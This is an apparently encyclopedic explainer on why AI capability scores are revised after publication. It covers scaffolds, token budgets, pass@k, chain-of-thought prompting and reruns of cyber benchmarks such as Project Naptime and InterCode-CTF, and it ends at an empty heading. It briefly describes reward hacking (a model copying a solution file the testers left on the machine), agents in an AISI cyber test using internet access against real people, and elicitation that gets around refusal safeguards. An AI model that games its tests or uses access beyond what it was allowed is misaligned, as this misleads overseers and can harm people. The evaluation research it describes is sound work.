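# Revising AI capability evaluation estimates after publication

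## What a capability estimate measures, and what can change it later

A capability estimate is a published figure or judgement of what an AI system can do, together with the conditions of the measurement. Developers publish estimates when they release a model. Government institutes publish them because some abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, are relevant to national security. Independent researchers use them to compare models and track progress. Most current estimates concern large language models, which learn from large collections of text and respond to text with text, including computer code and commands. An estimate is often a score, such as 62 of 100 programming problems solved, or a simulated company network taken over in three of ten attempts.

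Many capability estimates change after publication. Another team may get a higher score by giving the same model better tools, or someone may discover that the answer key was wrong or that the model had looked up the answers. Such a change is a revision if it concerns a system already tested or a trend already published. A higher score from a newer model is not a revision, because the older model's estimate stays the same.

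### How a test runs

In the simplest test, an evaluator asks the model a question and compares the reply with an answer key. Tests of agents, which act over many steps, are more complex. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) defines their parts. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a criterion of success, a trial is one attempt at it, a grader is whatever scores the result, and a transcript is the complete record of the trial. The scaffold, which many writers call a harness, is the software that makes a model an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated turns. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with their graders.

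The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that it uses "capture the flag" exercises extensively. In such an exercise, the tester hides a short secret string, the flag, on a target computer. The scaffold gives the model a description of the task and access to a command line. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the text that the model reads next, and the model writes another command. This continues until the model submits a string or exhausts its token budget, the cap on how many tokens (words or fragments of words) it may read and write in one attempt. The grader then checks any submitted string against the flag.

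Models behave differently from one trial to the next, so testers repeat each task and have to decide how to count. A common measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Suppose a model tries one task ten times and succeeds twice. Its pass@1 is 20%. To get pass@5, imagine drawing five of the ten attempts at random. There are 252 possible draws, and 56 of them contain nothing but failures, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. For c successes in n attempts the formula is

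pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) is the standard reference for this estimator. It also explains why the obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, fails: that gives 67% here, and it runs low consistently.

The 20% and 78% figures come from the same ten attempts. An attacker who can see when a break-in has worked may care only about the 78%. A company whose software must work every time would look instead at what Anthropic calls pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. In this example, it is about 2% for k = 2.

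### Why the score belongs to the model and its setup

The same model can score very differently when the scaffold, the software around it, changes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standard scaffold and 55.4% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the spread among six leading models under the standard scaffold, which scored within 4.9 points of one another. On a smaller benchmark of the same family, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another. Leaderboard entries are not controlled experiments, so other differences between the runs may explain part of some of these gaps.

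How much the scaffold matters also varies considerably by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports a coefficient for how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. It was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, where the choice of scaffold could substantially change which model looked best. The OnlineMind2Web figure is uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

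The computing resources available to an agent can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports experiments that ran one Claude model with one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and varied only those resources. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with the benchmark's specifications strictly enforced. Increasing resources up to about three times the specifications mostly prevented crashes, and the score stayed within the noise. Beyond that, the agent began to succeed by means that tight limits rule out, such as installing large software libraries.

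A score can be written as S(m, e), the score of model m under elicitation e. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, by prompting, tools, extra compute or further training. The letter e stands for one complete choice of prompt, scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and hardware. A headline such as "model m scores 46%" leaves out e.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) gives examples of what goes into e, including prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. AISI cites research that found such techniques improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. AISI's 2024 account of its work also lists further training on the subject of the test and ways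 around the safeguards that make a model refuse. If those safeguards stay in place, evaluators may mistake a refusal for an inability.

The largest recent change in practice is in the token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), an AISI study, allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults. When the text grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. The model could also resubmit after a wrong answer, though it was told whether its answer was right in only some runs. Budgets have since become a practical problem. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and the institute has released a tool that stops running tasks once their results are precise enough.

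Testers also restrict e for reasons unrelated to measurement. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Most work resumed around the start of October under new arrangements. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these as tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests. If a model scores lower than it did before, the new arrangements may be the reason.

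### The published score as a lower bound

Let c(e) be the cost of an elicitation, in money, computing or expert time, and let C be some limit on that cost. The best score that anyone could get from the model within the limit is

S*(m, C) = the maximum of S(m, e) over every e with c(e) ≤ C.

A tester publishes the score for one choice, e₀. If e₀ is within the budget C, it is one of the candidates for the maximum, so S(m, e₀) ≤ S*(m, C). The published score is therefore a lower bound on the true value, provided the measured successes are valid. The difference, S*(m, C) − S(m, e₀), is the elicitation gap. The bound holds even if more compute sometimes hurts, as when long attempts go astray, because the maximum also covers shorter budgets.

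Nobody can try every e, so nobody observes S* directly. AISI wrote in 2024 that it was a long way from being able to claim results close to the ceiling a well-motivated actor might reach. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, on simulated networks with a budget of 100 million tokens. Performance was still rising when the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues present their results as a lower bound because they used simple general methods and did not tune the scaffold to each benchmark.

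The cost limit gives the bound a practical meaning. Without it, "elicitation" could include retraining the model into something else, or guessing until a guess happened to be right. The relevant C depends on whose use of the model is being assessed. AISI's protocol treats malicious actors as differing in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing, so the same model has a higher S* for a well-funded team than for an amateur.

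A score may not be a valid lower bound on a model's capability if some of its successes are invalid. Suppose a model passes 40 tasks out of 100, but the transcripts reveal that in six of them it copied a solution file that the testers had left on the machine. The evidence then supports a lower bound of 34. The model might have been able to solve some of the six without copying, but nobody has seen it do so, and a published score of 40 could exceed what it can legitimately achieve. Copying the file is reward hacking, which means obtaining a passing score by a route that the test's designers did not intend or had forbidden. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can also invalidate the bound and is harder to detect, because a remembered answer can look like a reasoned one. A grader that accepts wrong answers has the same effect, whereas one that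 rejects right answers makes the score too low but leaves the bound valid.

Tuning can also inflate a score. A tester who tries fifty prompts on a set of tasks and reports the best result on those same tasks has partly selected for luck. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes AISI, therefore recommends splitting the tasks. The tester uses two to five tasks for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70 to 80% for tuning, and leaves the remaining 20 to 30% untouched until the final run. Chance still affects the final score, especially in small samples. In a test of twelve tasks, one lucky success adds about eight percentage points, so the lower end of the confidence interval is a safer bound than the score.

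### Four causes of revision

The simplest cause of a later change is better elicitation. The model m stays the same, but a better elicitation method e₁ replaces e₀, and the score rises. The old score is still the correct value of S(m, e₀), but the estimate of S* changes. The improvement may come from the original testers or from others. AISI and the company Irregular, for example, both got more successes from existing models on their private cyber tests by allowing larger budgets. For this reason, AISI's 2024 account called for new tests after several kinds of events that can follow a model's release, including new tools, new agent frameworks and access to further training.

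Defects in tasks or grading can move a score in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…", and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could reproduce their results exactly. After repairs and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Anthropic's account does not include a breakdown of the 53-point increase between the repairs and the scaffold change.

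Correcting a statistical error or making a different statistical choice can change an estimate even if every recorded pass and failure stays the same. Using the shortcut for pass@k is one such error. Evaluators can also legitimately choose whether to estimate accuracy on exactly the questions tested or on the wider population of questions they represent. In its report AI 800-3 (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, analysed 22 models on three benchmarks and found that an explicit statistical model that accounts for differences in question difficulty often gives a more precise measure of the uncertainty than the usual methods.

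Choices of this kind matter most for quantities estimated from a fitted curve. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. To estimate it, researchers need human times for the tasks and a curve that relates those times to the model's success. The doubling time is how long the best time horizon takes to double across successive generations of models, and estimating it requires a second fit on top of the first. This trend can also change as newer models are added to the data. For cyber tasks, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and later at around half that. Two models released since then, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, have outpaced even the faster trend.

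The last cause is a change in the system while its name stays the same. AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Mythos Preview. The earlier one could not finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The later one solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported. A reader who followed only the name might credit the improvement to better elicitation, when m itself had changed. Performance can also fall under the same name. The International Network's guidance warns that companies hosting the same model may run it with a shorter memory for text or with its internal numbers rounded to save computing, and that software faults can degrade it unnoticed.

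A pass rate alone doesn't show what produced it. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an account of AISI's practice, notes that the rate doesn't show whether better elicitation, through further engineering, would let the model solve more tasks. Testers have to read the transcripts to distinguish a crash, a refusal or a faulty grader from a real error of reasoning. They also need a record of the exact version and settings used.

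### Fixed tests and opponents who adapt

Everything so far assumes a static evaluation, in which the designers fix the tasks, attacks or defences in advance and nothing in the test responds to the system being tested. But security is often a contest in which an adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes method in response, and the defender can do the same, so the result depends on the opponent's choices as well as on m and e. The simulated networks in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Success there is a lower bound on what the model can do to similar undefended networks, but not to actively defended ones. Static tests of a defence underestimate how often an adaptive attacker will beat it. If a filter stops 95 of 100 attacks from a fixed list, such an attacker can still use the five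 that got through and invent others, so the filter's owner should expect a failure rate of at least 5%.

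## GPT-3 and step-by-step prompting, 2020 to 2022

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could do many tasks after reading an instruction or a few examples, but it did badly on problems that take several steps. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested it on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. GPT-3 solved 3.3% of them when given only the question, and 8.1% when first given eight solved examples, the standard method in 2020. With a prompt that led it to write out its working before answering, the same model solved 44.3% with no further training.

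### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their illustration starts with an ordinary prompt containing one solved example and one new question. In the example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3, and the answer is 11. The new question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more, and the model wrongly answered 27.

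Wei and colleagues then changed only the example, adding the steps before the answer 11: Roger started with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model followed the same pattern for the apples, writing that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

A language model writes one token at a time, predicting each from the text so far, including what it has already written. Once it has written "3", it only has to add 6. A model that answers directly has to do both the subtraction and the addition before it writes anything.

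Extra text alone doesn't produce the gain from step-by-step prompting. Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem, and scores stayed about the same as with ordinary prompts. Putting the steps after the answer didn't help either. Writing only an equation helped on one-step and two-step problems but did little on GSM8K, a harder set of mathematical word problems.

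Eight handwritten step-by-step examples raised the GSM8K score of Google's largest PaLM model, which has 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), from 17.9% to 56.9%. Only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more improved. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues also read 50 correct answers from another large Google model and found sound reasoning behind 48 of them. This suggests that the successes are valid, which matters if the new score is to serve as a lower bound on capability.

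### One added sentence

Kojima and colleagues showed that much of the gain needs no examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. They then gave that reasoning back to the model, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the next number as its answer. Most of their experiments used text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

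| Prompt | GPT-3 (2020), MultiArith | text-davinci-002, MultiArith | text-davinci-002, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3% | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples, answers only | 8.1% | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Question plus the added sentence | 19.0% | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with written steps | 44.3% | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Each column gives the results for one unchanged model m under four choices of e. The 17.7% score underestimated what text-davinci-002 could do on MultiArith by at least 75 percentage points.

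The trend with model size changed too. Asked directly, PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters solved 2.1%, 7.0% and 12.5% of GSM8K. With the added sentence, they solved 2.4%, 10.5% and 43.0%. Anyone extrapolating from the first set of scores would have greatly underestimated what larger models could already do.

Some of the before-and-after differences are less reliable than these. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% without the added sentence and 54.8% with it. Guessing should get about half of such questions right, so the 12.7% probably reflects replies that the grader couldn't read as a yes or a no. When Kojima and colleagues changed the final phrase to "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without any reasoning, which reduced the gain to half a point. The same change raised the MultiArith baseline only to 22.7%, leaving a gain of more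 than 56 points.

The wording of the added sentence also mattered. Nine phrases that encouraged reasoning scored between 45.7% and 78.7% on MultiArith, and "Let's think step by step" scored highest. Choosing the best phrase on the same problems slightly inflates its score, but the runner-up, the single word "First", scored 77.3%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as no added sentence. Another of the nine, which asked the model to split the problem into steps, scored 72.2%. Reynolds and McDonell had published that phrase in 2021 but hadn't measured its effect across a range of benchmarks. Anyone who ran that test could therefore have found much of the improvement.

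On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the added sentence lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%, and the model sometimes ended its reasoning with several options instead of one. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, a later meta-analysis of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, likewise found that step-by-step prompting produced large gains mainly in mathematics and logic.

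### BIG-Bench Hard

GPT-3's low and high scores on MultiArith appeared in the same paper. BIG-Bench Hard is closer to a strict revision, because the low scores were published first. *Beyond the Imitation Game* had introduced BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 450 contributors, focused on tasks thought to be beyond the models of the time. The models performed poorly compared with human raters.

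Suzgun and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, selected tasks on which no reported model score had beaten the average human rater. They excluded tasks with fewer than 103 examples, more than three subtasks or answers that were awkward to grade, and re-ran the remaining 23 with chain-of-thought prompts. According to Hecate He's (2022) article for the news site Synced, PaLM now beat the average rater on 10 tasks, InstructGPT (the instruction-following GPT-3) on 15, and Codex, OpenAI's programming model, on 17.

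These counts somewhat overstate the prompt's effect. The 23 tasks were selected using previously reported scores, so a model that wasn't among those tested earlier might have passed some of them even when asked directly. Comparing each model's scores with and without chain-of-thought prompts is more reliable, and the prompts produced double-digit improvements for all three models.

In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues repeated the test with Codex and closely matched the published accuracies on every task except word sorting. They also found mistakes in the original prompts. One worked example changed −41 to −61 halfway through, multiplied it by −3 and still gave 123, the correct answer to the original problem. Suzgun and colleagues confirmed errors in three tasks and accepted the corrections.

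Mistakes in the examples had apparently done little harm, so Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the examples with deliberately nonsensical steps that still ended in the right answer. Codex did almost as well with these as with valid examples, and better than when it answered directly. The experiment covered only one model and one set of invalid examples. The higher scores still stand, but the result undermines the explanation that the model learns correct reasoning from the examples. The examples may mostly show the model what form a reply should take, which would also explain why one sentence can replace them.

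### Compute-equivalent gain

A 30-point gain on one benchmark may represent a larger or smaller improvement than a 30-point gain on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. It equals C′/C, where C is the computing used to train a model that is tested with the improvement, such as a better prompt, and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model would need to reach the same score without it.

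On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM with chain-of-thought prompting beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM without it. Both models had trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute differed in proportion to their size, by a factor of 540/62, or about 9. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore improved performance more than a roughly ninefold increase in training compute did.

Davidson and colleagues applied the method to published results for prompts, tools, agent scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and further training on selected data. Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20. The smallest was 1, for a model whose translation did not improve significantly when it had access to a translation tool. The largest was above 3,900, for training GPT-3 to follow instructions, as measured by which replies people preferred. That figure overstates the improvement,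 because the training had optimised for those same preferences and brought no gain on many other language benchmarks. Extra training typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Chain-of-thought prompting needs no training, but it can increase the compute needed for each answer up to tenfold.

The individual estimates are weak, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. They ran no experiments, and when a paper allowed several comparisons on a benchmark, they generally used the one with the highest gain. Researchers may also have picked benchmarks that suited the methods they were presenting. The largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and inflated the estimated gain from prompting.

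When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate for chain-of-thought prompting with a different family of models, they found only 1.2- to 2-fold gains on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one when neither used the prompt, so the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05. The drop from 9 is partly due to the choice of tasks, since few of the datasets were mathematical. Even so, the ninefold estimate is a poor guide to the general benefit of step-by-step prompting.

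Another problem is that a huge compute-equivalent gain may only reflect how little extra training compute helps on a benchmark. If the benchmark score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in training compute, an improvement of g points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(g/b). A ten-point improvement is therefore a gain of 10 if b is 10, but 100,000 if b is 2. One such fit, for further training on scientific text combined with a majority vote among answers, produced a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics test, and Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. The measure can't be used for many agent tasks, because a bare model of any size can't attempt them.

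Controlled experiments would remove some of these problems. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reports such experiments on a small version of GPT-2, but they test training algorithms, not prompts. The published gains from prompts and tools are best read as rough orders of magnitude for particular benchmarks. Multiplying them together would be a mistake, since Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when several improvements apply to the same task.

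### After reasoning models

Developers have since trained models to write out their steps without being asked. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) traces this development from chain-of-thought prompts to OpenAI's o1-preview (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), whose training rewarded it for setting out its thinking in a marked section of the reply. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that asking such reasoning models to think step by step brought only marginal benefits, while responses took 20 to 80% longer.

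In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, was about 9 on a set of difficult science questions. Across several models and benchmarks, the central estimate was around 10, within a range of 1 to 100. Whether this counts as a revision of GPT-4o's estimate depends on the cost limit C. If o1 is GPT-4o with further training, that training is a form of elicitation, and Epoch AI thinks it probably added less than 20% to the compute. OpenAI could do this training, but users who could only send prompts to GPT-4o could not.

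Step-by-step prompting still raises some models' scores and lowers others', so an evaluator who uses one prompt for every model will underestimate some of them. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning at several levels of difficulty. At one level, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by 15.6 points. At the hardest level, most of the open models lost 14 to 27 points, largely because the written reasoning left too little room for an answer in the required format.

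How long a reasoning model thinks now matters more than whether the prompt asks it to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an optional extended thinking mode, which multiplied its output by 10 to 20 in Epoch AI's tests. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the model's gain over its predecessor to longer thinking and the rest to training. A short run can therefore understate a reasoning model's ability, much as testing GPT-3 without step-by-step prompts understated its ability. AISI found a similar gap for agents when its later tests used larger token budgets.

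## Hacking tests repeated with better agents, 2024

In 2024, two teams repeated published tests of hacking ability and reported much higher scores. Google's Project Zero, a group that looks for security flaws in software, scored 1.00 out of 1 in one category of a Meta benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05. Palisade Research solved 95% of a set of hacking puzzles, of which GPT-4 had solved 40%. Both teams made the models into more capable agents. They also changed the number of attempts, some of the tasks and, in Palisade's case, the models, so only part of each increase is a revision of an earlier estimate.

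### Meta's CyberSecEval 2

In *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could exploit flaws in programs typically about 100 lines long. Software generated most of the programs at random so that a model couldn't have memorised the answers. It also produced a working solution for each one to guarantee that the task was possible. Project Zero later repeated two categories of these tests. In the buffer-overflow tasks, the model has to supply an input that overruns the memory set aside for it and changes a nearby value. Changing the value at all earns 0.5, and changing it to one in the required range earns 1. In the advanced memory corruption tasks, the model has to make the program crash, and there is no partial credit.

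GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 on buffer overflows and 0.16 on memory corruption. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that none of the models did very well and that they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence "in their present states". But they expected the ability to grow as models got better at programming in general.

The test's format made these tasks harder than they had to be. The model received the program and had to reply with only the attacking input. It couldn't write out any reasoning, although researchers had known for two years that step-by-step prompting helped, and it couldn't run the program to see what its input did. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, considered this unrealistic because human researchers find such flaws by forming a guess, testing it and trying again.

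### Project Naptime

Glazunov and Brand had been building a scaffold called Naptime, which gives a model roughly the tools a human researcher would use. The model can look through the source code, run Python scripts for calculations, and use a debugger to watch the program as it runs. When the model reports success, the scaffold automatically checks whether the program crashed or printed the required score. Each attempt can take up to 16 steps. They ran up to 20 separate attempts per task because models rarely explored several different ideas within one attempt.

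They announced an improvement of "up to 20x", with scores rising from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows and from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory corruption. Before using Naptime, they had repeated Meta's test with its original prompt and got scores similar to Meta's, so a change in the model probably doesn't explain the increase. The results for GPT-4 Turbo show how much each change contributed.

| GPT-4 Turbo's setup | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, repaired tasks |
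|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 | – |
| Meta's prompt, repeated by Project Zero, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same prompt, better crash detection, 1 attempt | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Same prompt, 20 attempts (better crash detection for memory corruption) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 10 attempts | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

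The twentyfold figure is a score from ten or more attempts divided by a score from one. When both scores come from 20 attempts, the improvement is fivefold, from 0.20 to 1.00. When both come from one attempt, it is about 35-fold, from 0.02 to 0.71, but a ratio with such a small denominator means little. The differences are more informative. Naptime added 0.69 with one attempt and 0.80 with 20. Repetition alone could not have had this effect, because every success with Meta's prompt earned only half marks. Glazunov and Brand therefore expected those scores to level off at about 0.50 however many attempts they allowed.

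Which estimate is better, 0.71 or 1.00, depends on whether an attacker can try again. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from targets that retain the effects of earlier attempts. Someone with a copy of a program can attack it as often as they like, while a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Naptime's tasks were resettable.

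The scaffold helped some models far more than others. Over 20 attempts at the buffer-overflow tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 0.02 with Meta's prompt to 0.99 with Naptime, but GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only from 0.19 to 0.21. Glazunov and Brand argue that smaller models can't reliably combine so many tools. That is probably not the whole explanation, because neither Meta's prompt nor theirs included a sentence telling the model to look for a vulnerability. When they added one, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Naptime's first score for that model was therefore also a large underestimate.

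### The memory-corruption scores

The reported rise from 0.24 to 0.76 compares two different models. The best memory corruption score in Meta's test was 0.24, but GPT-4 Turbo, which later reached 0.76, had scored only 0.16.

Part of GPT-4 Turbo's increase came from the grading. A program that corrupts its own memory doesn't always crash, so Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects such errors consistently. This doubled the model's score with Meta's prompt to 0.32, with no agent and no extra attempts. Naptime added only another 0.04 in a single attempt, but over 20 attempts it scored 0.76, compared with 0.42 without it.

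Glazunov and Brand then found that some of the programs had an unintended easy solution. A routine check stopped these programs when they read an invalid character, and the grader counted this as a crash. Triggering the check broke no rule, since the task was to crash the program, but it is little evidence of skill with memory flaws. After removing the check and rerunning everything, Glazunov and Brand got 0.55 for GPT-4 Turbo instead of 0.76, and the best score was now Gemini 1.5 Pro's 0.58. With the same number of attempts and the same crash detection, GPT-4 Turbo's gain from Naptime shrank to 0.23 (0.32 without Naptime, 0.55 with it). In a single attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime than without it, at 0.22 against 0.27.

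Higher scores were still possible. On the unrepaired tasks, allowing Gemini 1.5 Pro 32 steps per attempt instead of 16 raised its score from 0.60 to 0.76. AISI later measured the same effect with larger token budgets.

Naptime proves that Meta's buffer-overflow score badly underestimated GPT-4 Turbo, which could solve nearly all of those tasks, but it doesn't refute Meta's practical conclusion that such models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand thought that substantial progress was needed before these tools would have a meaningful effect on security researchers' daily work. Every benchmark task contains a flaw that the input reaches by a known route, whereas much of real research is working out where to look. Glazunov and Brand also didn't repeat Meta's other exploitation tests, such as attacks on databases, where GPT-4 Turbo had scored 20% and most models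 zero.

### InterCode-CTF, from 40% to 95%

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks from picoCTF, a hacking competition for high-school students. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues published the first full results in *Language Agents as Hackers* (2023). They gave GPT-4 a command line and up to 10 turns per task, and it solved 40. It found the flag within its first few turns or not at all, and when an approach failed, it tended to repeat the same commands with small changes. They concluded that such agents had rudimentary security knowledge but could not carry out multi-step tasks "out-of-the-box".

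Google also tested its Gemini 1.0 models on capture-the-flag tasks. *Gemini* (2023) reported that the larger models could solve various entry-level challenges, but that all the models struggled with challenges that needed longer exploration and planning. Google DeepMind later reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 InterCode-CTF tasks, or 29%.

In September 2024, a scaffold called EnIGMA solved 72 of 100 tasks. Its main novelty was a set of interactive tools, which are programs that stay open and accept one command after another. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported that Palisade's agent had solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%, without any interactive tools.

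The four tests that produced 29%, 40%, 72% and 95% used different models, task lists and numbers of attempts, so the sequence is not a single estimate rising. Turtayev and colleagues also ran several models on the same 85 tasks, which makes it possible to separate the effects of some of these differences.

| Scaffold | Model | Attempts | Solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 10 turns | GPT-4 | 1 | 40 |
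| Original, 10 turns | GPT-4 | 10 | 53 |
| Original, 10 turns | GPT-4o | 1 | 26 |
| Original, 10 turns | GPT-4o | 10 | 43 |
| Original, 10 turns | o1-preview | 1 | 49 |
| Palisade's, 30 turns | GPT-4o-mini, with plans from o1-preview | 5 | 71 |
| Palisade's, 30 turns | GPT-4o alone | 5 | 79 |
| Palisade's, 30 turns | GPT-4o, with plans from o1-preview | 5 | 81 |

**Excluded tasks.** Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks. Twelve needed unavailable internet resources, two needed a model that could see images, and one depended on a website that had since changed. GPT-4 solved 40 tasks in their rerun, as it had in 2023, but its score rose from 40% to 47% because the total fell from 100 tasks to 85. The exclusions also affect the comparison with EnIGMA. Out of the full 100 tasks, Palisade's agent solved at least 81 and EnIGMA solved 72, a gap of at least nine points instead of 23. According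 to a comparison by Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, EnIGMA also didn't use repeated attempts, while Palisade's agent had five.

**Repeated attempts.** Ten attempts instead of one gained GPT-4 13 tasks and GPT-4o 17.

In the original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 14 fewer tasks than the older GPT-4. Formatting may partly explain this, since Turtayev and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote valid commands and submitted flags more reliably with a feature that forces its output into a fixed structure. In the new scaffold, even the small GPT-4o-mini solved 71 tasks when o1-preview wrote its plans, many more than GPT-4 had solved in the original scaffold.

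Changing the scaffold had the largest effect. With the new scaffold, GPT-4o alone solved 79 tasks in five attempts, compared with 43 in ten attempts with the old one.

### What the new scaffold changed

The original scaffold showed the model only its last five commands and the first 500 characters of each result. Palisade's showed the whole history, with up to 3,500 characters per result, and had more hacking software preinstalled. It also used ReAct, a method in which the model writes a thought before each command, and added a planning step partway through.

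To find out which changes mattered, Turtayev and colleagues altered one feature of the best agent at a time. The agent solved eight fewer tasks with the original way of reading the model's commands, and four fewer with 10 turns instead of 30. It solved three fewer when they removed any one of the planning step, the extra software or the longer time limit for commands, and two fewer when GPT-4o did the planning instead of o1-preview. Differences of two or three tasks out of 85 could easily be chance.

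The losses from the scaffold changes in this list add up to 21 tasks, well short of the 36-task difference between the old and new scaffolds for GPT-4o. Some features may compensate for each other, so that removing just one does little harm. Turtayev and colleagues also never removed ReAct, which they considered their most important improvement, and never varied the number of attempts, so the experiment can't show how much either contributed to the 95%.

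ReAct doesn't help on every kind of task. In earlier experiments with GPT-3.5, *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) found that switching from a simpler method to ReAct raised the success rate on database questions from 47.3% to 58.7% but lowered it on command-line tasks from 46.5% to 20.5%. The comparison favours the simpler method, which stopped as soon as an answer was correct, while the ReAct agent had to decide when it had finished.

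Palisade's team improved its agent over several weeks while measuring it on the same 85 tasks. Choosing the best-scoring setup can hardly explain the increase from 43 tasks solved to 79, though it might explain the last few.

### The contamination check

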